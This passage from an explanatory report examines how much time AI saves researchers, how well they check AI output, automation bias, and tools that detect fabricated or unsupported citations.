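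The real gains were probably larger, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people more selective. Others had trouble recording their time because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

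People who like AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which raises the average estimate of time saved, and less likely to join a trial that may stop them from using it, which lowers the measured gain. The true saving for developers at the time was therefore probably in the wide range between the few percent measured in the second trial and the doubling or tripling of speed that users often report.

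Another difficulty is that people use AI for work they would never have done by hand. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour, when it would have taken her two days by hand. She has worked many times faster, but she hasn't saved two days, because without AI she wouldn't have built the dashboard at all, and it may not be worth the hour she spent on it.

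The same problem affects estimates from records of AI use. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. By this estimate, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit and believes the true increase in productivity is substantially lower.

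*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which research staff were timed on a task that, with AI, consisted almost entirely of checking. Thirteen clinical research coordinators, who help to run medical trials, extracted information such as the schedule of events from trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. Each coordinator worked on one protocol with an empty spreadsheet and on another with a spreadsheet that AI had already filled in, which the coordinator reviewed and corrected.

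The median time fell from roughly 150 minutes by hand to 90 minutes with AI, a reduction of 40%. The average reduction was smaller, at 47 minutes, or about 28%. The spreadsheet of AI entries was ready when the coordinators started, so they did no prompting and spent the 90 minutes checking and correcting. Accepting the entries unchecked would have saved all of the roughly 150 minutes, so checking and correcting used up about 60% of the possible saving and left 40%.

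That is a substantial saving, even after counting the time spent on human oversight. But the task suits AI particularly well, because the coordinators could look up each entry in the source document. A researcher who checks a summary of twenty papers has far more to read, and one who checks a statistical analysis may have no source to compare it with. The experiment was also small, and its time savings do not account for time later lost to any errors the coordinators overlooked.

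### Counting papers

Some studies measure what researchers publish instead of relying on self-reports. Hao and colleagues found that AI users published about three times as much as non-users, but this doesn't show how much time AI saves, even if AI caused the whole difference. A scientist could publish more because AI made her faster, because she worked longer hours, or because she stopped checking.

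In the invented example, the researcher finishes a script in 20 minutes without checking, or in 66 minutes if she spends 40 checking it and repairs the errors she finds. Skipping the check lets her produce more than three times as many scripts in the same time, but each contains five times as many uncaught errors on average, so she adds errors to the literature about sixteen times as fast. Someone who counted only her scripts would conclude that skipping the check made her more productive.

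Codreanu and colleagues point out that published papers appear with a delay and are an imperfect guide to who uses AI. Evidence about the papers' quality arrives even later, because finding an error and correcting or retracting the paper can take years. Publication records may therefore show a rise in output long before they show the errors that came with it.

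## Do researchers catch AI errors when they check?

The more AI errors researchers catch when they check, the fewer end up in the literature. In the example of the cleaning script, a 40-minute check was worthwhile because it caught 80% of the errors. If it caught only 40%, the researcher would lose 33 minutes on average by using AI. To break even, she would have to catch about 63%. The share of errors caught is hard to measure in real research, but researchers have described how they check AI-written code, and experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers from AI.

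### How researchers check code

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts that researchers wrote in July and August 2025. Each researcher described one recent programming task, how they had used AI for it, and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked at American universities, and student research assistants were the largest group. In 52.8% of the 506 accounts that could be classified, the researcher had run the generated code. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected results), and 2.0% mentioned review by another person.

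Code can run and still be wrong, as with the wrongly ordered brain scans, and this can also happen when it combines data. Suppose a researcher has questionnaires from 200 patients in one table and their blood tests in another, and asks a language model for code that merges the two by patient number. One clinic, with 30 of the patients, wrote its numbers as "B-017" in the first table and "B017" in the second. By default, many programming tools keep only the rows that match in both tables. The code then drops all 30 patients without an error message, and the merged table of 170 looks normal. If that clinic treats sicker patients than the others, later results are distorted.

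The simplest test counts the patients after the merge and stops the program if there are fewer than 200. This takes a line or two of code. A list of the unmatched patient numbers then shows what went wrong. Some respondents tested AI-written code on small made-up files for which they already knew the answer. That tests a program's logic well, but it would miss this error unless the made-up patient numbers were inconsistent in the same way.

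The table lists some of the methods O'Brien and colleagues counted, with an assessment of whether each would reveal the missing patients. Many accounts included more than one method.

| How researchers judged the code | Share of the 506 accounts | Would it reveal the missing patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% | No, because it runs without an error |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% | Only if they looked at the number of rows |
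| Read the code | 19.4% | Probably not, because the merge command looks correct |
| Inspected a graph | 16.2% | Probably not, because 170 points look much like 200 |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% | Yes, if they knew how many patients to expect |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% | Yes, if one of the tests counts the patients |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% | Probably not, unless the AI also examines the data |
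| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% | Perhaps, if that person knows the data |

These shares are minimums, because someone who wrote only that she ran the code may also have looked at the output. A quick check is sometimes enough, as when a researcher asks for thicker lines on a graph and can see whether she got them. Running the code is weaker evidence when the task is to fix a bug, because an error message can also disappear if the code now skips the data that caused it. Yet 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging mentioned no other check.

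Respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to which methods they described or how many they used. It was more closely related to their trust in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and their confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). Perhaps people who trust a tool feel sure of its output without testing it. But short written accounts are a crude record of what people did, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect a real relationship. In any case, a co-author will learn more by asking how code was tested than by asking whether the researcher is sure it is right.

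Most of these researchers used chatbots, not agents that can run code and write their own tests. Automated tests are probably more common now, but researchers who rely on an agent's tests still have to judge whether it tested the right things.

### What people do after finding an error

Catching an error does little good if the researcher draws the wrong conclusion from it. In a May 2026 survey for *The Verification Gap*, Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026) asked 373 medical students, doctors and faculty members in Pakistan what they would do if they discovered that one reference in AI-generated content was fabricated. Just over half (54.2%) would remove the reference and keep using the rest, while 26.5% would check all the remaining content first. Another 16.9% would continue, because they expect occasional errors.

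Removing only the fabricated reference is risky for two reasons. The sentence it supported may remain in the text without a source. Finding one fabricated reference also makes it more likely that others are fabricated. Suppose half of a model's answers concern well-covered topics, where 1% of references are fabricated, and half concern obscure topics, where 20% are. If a researcher doesn't know which kind of topic an answer concerns, she should expect about one in ten of its references to be fabricated. But if she checks one at random and finds that it is fabricated, the topic is almost certainly obscure, and she should expect about one in five of the answer's other references to be fabricated.

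In the same survey, 59.2% said they usually did not verify AI output before using it, and only 1.3% verified nearly all of it. Most of the eating disorder researchers who used AI said they always verified it. Question wording may explain part of this difference. In the Pakistani survey, the answer option for not verifying also mentioned using AI mainly to save time, so some respondents may have chosen it for that reason. Also, 85.8% reported that they had once found an error by checking and had changed how they used AI as a result, which is hard to reconcile with most respondents usually not checking.

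Sajjad and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and relied on self-reported answers, so the percentages may not hold for Pakistani medicine in general. Still, 40.2% of respondents said they had never heard that AI can fabricate references, and people are unlikely to look for a problem they don't know about. About 56% of respondents with formal research training usually did not verify, compared with 62% of those without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

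### Automation bias

People who check an AI's answer may still be influenced by it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A researcher makes the first kind of error if she accepts a model's summary even though she remembers that the paper found the opposite, and the second if she never asks about side effects because the summary doesn't mention any.

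Some of the clearest evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Their accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones, while that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

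The suggestions in that experiment were simulated ratings without any text. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested advice from a language model on 44 doctors, all of whom had completed twenty hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while for the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

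Doctors with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better unaided. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without it. It also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If scientists do the same, they will check least effectively where checking takes the most work, such as in a long analysis script or a summary of many papers.

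### Do explanations and sources help?

An explanation might make a model's wrong answer easier to catch, because the reasoning may contain a visible error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a fictional language model's answer to each. The team had written the answers and made half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

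| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Participants often agreed with wrong answers in all conditions, partly because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

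Participants could open the sources to check an answer, but 189 of the 308 never did. Those who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). When the model was wrong, they gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when participants had sources but did not open them. More careful people were probably more likely to open sources, which may explain part of this difference. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate. Fabricated or irrelevant ones could easily have done harm by making the model's answer look well supported.

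Visible contradictions also seemed to help participants reject wrong answers. For example, the wrong answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave population figures that implied about half. When an explanation contradicted itself, 69.7% of participants agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and each concerned a different question, so those questions may have been easier.

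The best format also depends on how often the model is right. Kim and colleagues made half the answers wrong, far more than a good model would get wrong on most factual questions. Assuming participants behaved the same way with a more accurate model, sources alone would lead to the most correct answers only if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, an answer with both sources and an explanation would be best. The product that reduces over-reliance the most can therefore leave its users with fewer correct answers, because they also reject more of the model's correct ones.

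### Warnings and added effort

Many AI products warn users that the model can make mistakes. A designer can also make users do some work before they accept an answer, which researchers call adding friction. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such measures in an experiment with 400 people. Participants first worked on their own, answering logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimating the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from a language model, some of it good and some bad, and answered again.

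One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. Another saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red. A third saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The control group saw the plain advice. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
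|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three measures reduced the share of participants who followed bad advice. But participants who saw highlighted words, or had to work out the answer, also tended to follow less of the good advice. They seem to have become more suspicious of the advice in general, without getting much better at judging it. Only the reminder clearly improved how well participants distinguished good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic questions, not when they estimated the beans. Those who had to calculate the final number also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the question itself.

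The reminder's success is encouraging because a reminder takes almost no effort to add, but each participant answered only four questions. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day. Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly.

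In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, however, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often whether or not they saw the notice that it can make mistakes. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them. For example, a biologist would probably gain more from learning that a tool often confuses mouse and human studies than from learning that it is sometimes wrong.

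Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that many studies combine. A person has to suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it, and act on what she finds. Most of the experiments measured only whether people followed the wrong answer. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, checked and missed the error, or found a problem and used the answer anyway.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a language model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted false information in the model's answers. People who caught more of it tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted, while those who caught less of it often copied whole passages. Some of them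 hesitated and tried to check by asking the same model a follow-up question, but then accepted the false information anyway.

### When does human oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments made checking unusually hard. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants did not know the answers, and Bo and colleagues asked theirs not to consult other sources. A scientist reviewing an analysis in her own field, with the data in front of her, can check it much more easily. On this view, oversight works when the checker could do the task unaided and can compare the output with an independent standard.

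O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a check's formality matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI. Running the code, looking at its output, or asking the model to explain it adds no outside evidence. A calculation by hand, an older program that does the same job, or a colleague's review adds evidence that is at least partly independent. Checking the patient count does too, because the researcher knew there were 200 patients before the model wrote anything.

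The medical studies only partly support this reply. Expertise clearly helped the radiologists, but it did not prevent most of the errors. The doctors in Pakistan could also use conventional diagnostic resources, yet the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. A standard helps only if people use it, and they may not bother if the answer already looks right. An automated test has the advantage that, once written, it runs every time, even when the researcher is tired or sees no reason for doubt.

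Researchers can also stay independent of the model by reaching their own answer before seeing its answer. Bo and colleagues required this of everyone in their experiment, and they note that the requirement may have made participants think harder. Participants with no further safeguard still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. A researcher who does the task first also saves little or no time by using the model, unless they do so for only a small sample of the work.

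A second AI system can quickly provide a somewhat independent check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93 because they missed different errors. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human readers may also have trouble with omissions, since every remaining sentence can be correct. A checklist of what a paper should report might help. Litvak did not count false alarms, which take time to investigate, or test human reviewers on the same papers. Only two of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned comparing the output with another AI tool.

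A checker who knows less than the model can also make its output worse. If the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had treated a model that was right 95% of the time the same way, they would have been right about 77% of the time even with sources and explanations, compared with 95% if they had accepted every answer. People would probably trust a model more after seeing it succeed so often. But Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A scientist who rejects a correct analysis because it contradicts her expectations loses the benefit of the tool and may miss a discovery.

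Many researchers also could not do the task unaided. In accounts of AI-assisted programming, researchers with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, which suggests that many were asking for code they could not have written. A good independent standard can sometimes make up for missing expertise. One respondent used AI to write a function whose mathematics he did not fully understand, then tested it on cases whose correct results he knew. This can work well for code with a clear right answer, as long as the tests include situations where the code is likely to fail. It is much harder when interpreting interviews or choosing between two statistical models, because the researcher may have no known answer to compare with.

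## Can retrieval and automatic checks stop fabricated references?

A reference is easier to check than an interpretation because the cited paper either exists or doesn't, and public databases list most papers. Even so, many fabricated references are reaching the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 fabricated ones appeared in 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

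Zhao and colleagues searched large databases for the title of each reference and counted the titles without a match. Misprints and obscure sources always leave some titles unmatched, but that share was stable until late 2022, so they attributed the later rise to fabrication, without judging each reference separately. By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The data end there, so the total for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend continued.

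A second audit looked for individual fabricated references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, which identifies a record in the main biomedical database, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 to 56.9. The number of affected papers per 10,000 is lower because some papers have several fabricated references.

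The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references in biomedicine. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers, since the papers they sampled from PubMed Central have about 51 references each. Topaz and colleagues found about one for every 195 papers in late 2025. Their *Lancet* count excluded fabricated references without PubMed numbers, which probably explains much of the gap and makes the count almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if something besides AI also made titles harder to match after 2022.

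Neither audit proves that AI produced any particular reference, because paper mills, which sell fake research papers, invent references too. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few such references, so editors can't solve the problem by looking for a handful of obviously fake papers.

### How fabrications get past people

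Topaz began the audit after he nearly published a fabricated reference himself. He told *National Business Daily* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He studies AI and knew that chatbots fabricate, so he checked every reference. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned one reference, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added. Topaz does not explain how he missed it, but the chatbot may have added it while editing a version he had already checked. Authors can guard against this by checking the list again after the last AI edit, or by never giving the chatbot the reference list.

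In another case, the authors probably started with real papers. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because of references that its editors could not verify. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the authors had asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the commentary matched nothing in public databases. (The authors had also used AI to create a figure, against the journal's rules.)

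A PubMed number contains no information about the paper's title or authors, so a language model that doesn't look it up can only produce a plausible reference. Ordinary reference-management software looks up the number and reliably gets the right record, so the authors took on a risk for a task that didn't need AI.

Moderators and peer reviewers miss most fabrications too. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the fabrications remained after publication. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a scan of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The scan found 100 fabricated references in more than fifty papers, each of which three to five experts had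 reviewed.

### Retrieval

Retrieval is meant to prevent fabricated references by giving the model real documents to cite. The system turns the user's question into search queries, ranks the documents it finds, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, along with their titles and authors. When the model attaches sources to the claims in its answer, it can copy references from this input, which is much easier than recalling them from training. But it can still make up references unless the software restricts citations to documents the system has found.

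*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study of early models without retrieval, in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Retrieval can make citations much more accurate. OpenScholar, which searches scientific papers before it answers, cited sources as accurately as human experts in its developers' tests, while GPT-4o fabricated 78% to 90% of its research citations, according to the University of Washington (2026). Sixteen scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of experts 51% of the time. GPT-4o's fabrication rate is higher than the older GPT-4's because the two studies set different tasks, so these figures do not show a trend.

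Newer AI research assistants rarely invent papers when they search. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five tools to find articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to Europe. The tools ran on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The team compared the results with 102 such articles identified by a published review. Every article that the five tools named was real, though two search reports attached wrong titles to real articles. A sixth tool named one article that does not exist, but the team excluded its search because the tool had used the review's own dataset.

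Each tool missed most of the literature, however. The best one found 42 of the 102 articles, and all five together found 57. Much of the problem was a lack of library access. When the team logged two coding agents into a university library, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79. A researcher who uses retrieval without a library login may get a list that has no fabrications but leaves out half the relevant articles, and checking the references on the list won't show which ones are missing.

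Web addresses are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten AI systems with web search, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses cited did not work and had no copy in a large web archive, so they had probably never existed.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program that tests links, so that they could replace broken ones before answering. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user does no extra work, so this safeguard preserves nearly all the time that AI saves. However, the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because websites block automated visitors, although most of those pages probably existed.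 A smaller model the team tried also ran the program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

### Matching references against databases

Citation checkers look for fabrications after someone has written the reference list. Suppose a manuscript cites a paper called "Sleep loss and memory in night-shift nurses". The checker separates the reference into its title, authors, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). It looks up the DOI, finds a paper about knee surgery, and then searches several databases for the title. If the nursing paper exists, the author has given the wrong DOI, which is an ordinary mistake. If no database lists it, the reference may be a fabrication. The checker also compares authors and years, because a model can attach invented authors to a real title.

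*CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a free tool that searches three databases and returns results within seconds. But the results are far from perfect. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 71 correct and 33 with serious problems, such as a false title, the wrong authors or a DOI that led nowhere.

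| Checker | Problem references it caught (of 33) | Correct references it wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The two checkers that caught nearly everything also flagged about half of the correct references. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and some tools work best with particular file formats. Still, every checker raised many false alarms, and Badalova and Mayr advise against treating any checker's results as final.

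Many false alarms start when a program reads a PDF badly. It may run words together or mistake part of an author's name for the title, and then search for a paper that nobody cited. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and could not match 939 of them, or 17%. But by İlter's own classification, 737 of the 939 were probably real papers whose details the software had garbled, and 154 had broken identifiers. Only 48, less than 1% of all the references, looked like pure fabrications. İlter has since changed the paper's title to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

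Other false alarms involve real sources that databases don't list, such as old books, technical reports and articles in small journals. False alarms can also occur when authors shorten titles. Topaz and colleagues give the example of "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a careless version of a much longer real title. A checker that requires an exact match would flag this reference, but allowing looser matches may let through a fabricated reference that resembles a real paper.

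Matching can also fail because the databases contain fabrications. When several papers cite the same non-existent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries, and their method counted a reference as valid if several papers had cited the same title. A checker is less likely to accept a fabricated reference if it searches for the article's own page or DOI instead of any mention of its title.

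### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a much better checker would flag more real references than fabricated ones, because nearly all references are real. If 100 of 100,000 references are fabricated, a checker that catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of real references would flag 95 fabricated references and 999 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
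| Real | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one in eleven flagged references is a fabrication, so a journal that automatically rejected every paper with a flag would turn away many honest authors. A paper whose 50 references are all real has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent. This is why *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes checks for student dissertations, recommends manual review of flagged references rather than automatic rejection.

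Reviewing the flags is still far less work than checking every reference. If looking up a reference by hand takes three minutes, the 1,094 flags take about 55 hours and all 100,000 references take 5,000, so the checker removes almost 99% of the work. It misses five fabrications, but people checking all 100,000 references by hand might well miss more.

How much time a checker saves depends mostly on how many false alarms it raises. At the false-alarm rates in Badalova and Mayr's test, checkers would wrongly flag between 28,000 and 75,000 of the 99,900 real references, and people would have to review a quarter to three quarters of the list. If checking a reference by hand takes three minutes, an author with 40 references would save about an hour with a checker that flags half of them, and nearly two hours with one that flags a single reference. Authors can reduce false alarms by giving the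 checker a structured file from their reference manager, so that it doesn't have to extract the details from a PDF.

The *Lancet* audit shows that false alarms can be made rare. Three reviewers examined 500 of its results and judged that 91% of the references labeled as fabricated really were. If that rate holds for all 4,046 references with that label, the system raised about 364 false alarms among 97.1 million references, or fewer than four per million. It kept false alarms rare by flagging a reference only if its PubMed number led to a different paper, then filtering the flags with software and a language model before searching for the title in four databases. These strict filters probably discard some fabrications too, but the reviewers did not measure how many. Strict filters suit an audit because it has to avoid false accusations. An author checking her own list would do better with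 a more sensitive tool, because she can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

Topaz wants publishers to run automatic checks before peer review, which would also spare reviewers from reading papers with made-up sources. The *Science* journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* already use tools to check references, and the publisher PLOS is exploring them, according to 李 and 梅. A spokesperson for *Science* said it had not found a fabricated reference in any of its published papers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the checks work, since *Science* might have had few fabrications without them.

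### Does the cited paper support the sentence?

A reference can pass every matching test and still be wrong because the cited paper doesn't contain the claim. With current systems, this seems to be a bigger problem than fabrication. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI agents gave when answering open questions in biomedicine. Only 0.7% led to no record, but a language model judged that 15.9% of those that led to a real paper did not support the claim. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. A checker that compares titles and numbers could catch this error, but only if the agent also gave the trial's title.

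Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on general web research. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. The share of supported claims also fell when the models searched more. With GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% with two searches or other tool calls to 17% with up to 150, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think that models lose track of which information came from which source. Their method may exaggerate the problem, because they assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, and they counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was unsure. But this wouldn't obviously explain why the share fell with more searching.

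Some newer tools compare the claim with the text of the cited paper. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that searches the full text of the source for relevant sentences and grades how well they support the claim. The table shows its six grades, applied to a hypothetical claim that daily walking lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people over 60.

| Grade | What the cited paper might contain |
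|---|---|
| Unrelated | A study of crop yields |
| Peripheral | A study of walking and body weight that does not discuss blood pressure |
| Misreported | A fall of 4 points, not 10 |
| Contradicted | A rise in blood pressure |
| Partially supported | A fall of 10 points, but only in people who already had high blood pressure |
| Accurate | A fall of 10 points in people over 60 |

The system treats the first four as major errors. A checker that only matches titles and authors would accept all six papers.

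Claim checking is slower and less certain than matching. It needs the full text, which is often behind a paywall, and the judge is usually a language model that can be wrong. When Jeong used a second judge from a different family of models, the share of citations judged unsupported fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. But a claim checker's flags are more likely to be right than matching's, because the problem it looks for is more common. Suppose 130 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 104 citations correctly and 87 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be right. Someone would have to read the relevant passage for each flag, but that is much less work than reading 1,000 papers.

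Researchers can make this work easier by asking for a table instead of an essay. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three tools fill in one row for each of the 102 articles, with a quotation and page number, and then used a program to search for each quotation in the article. All the quotations from Codex and Claude Code, two coding agents, were word for word. NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. To find the same errors in an essay, the researchers would have had to locate and check each quotation by hand.

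A tool can quote a source exactly and still misinterpret it. The three tools recognised all 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but they also classed as in-depth 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that only mention it. A claim can also match a source that is wrong. One tool described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, although the original definition is a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one. A claim checker would have approved that description. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

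### Asking a second model

Researchers can also ask several models the same question and compare the answers. This could help catch fabricated references because models may independently cite the same real paper but are less likely to invent the same fake one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested this with ten models and 69,557 citations. Citations given by at least three models were accurate 95.6% of the time, far more often than those given by fewer models.

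That is a large improvement, although about one in 23 of the citations the models agreed on was still wrong. The method also discards real papers that only one or two models mention, which are likely to include the obscure ones a researcher most needs help finding. A database search takes seconds and gives more direct evidence, so agreement between models is most useful for deciding what to check first.

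Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, makes a similar point about claims in general. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they can share an error, and when they disagree, their answers don't show which is right. He recommends asking each model separately, without showing it the others' answers or the researcher's view, because a model that sees another's answer may agree with it for that reason alone. He then recommends checking the answers against an outside source.

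The Spanish plume study shows how common shared errors can be. Codex wrongly classified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth discussions, and NotebookLM, which runs on a different company's model, did the same with 65. They must have made the same mistake on at least 47 articles, so a researcher who accepted a classification whenever the two tools agreed would have been wrong about more than half of the 84.

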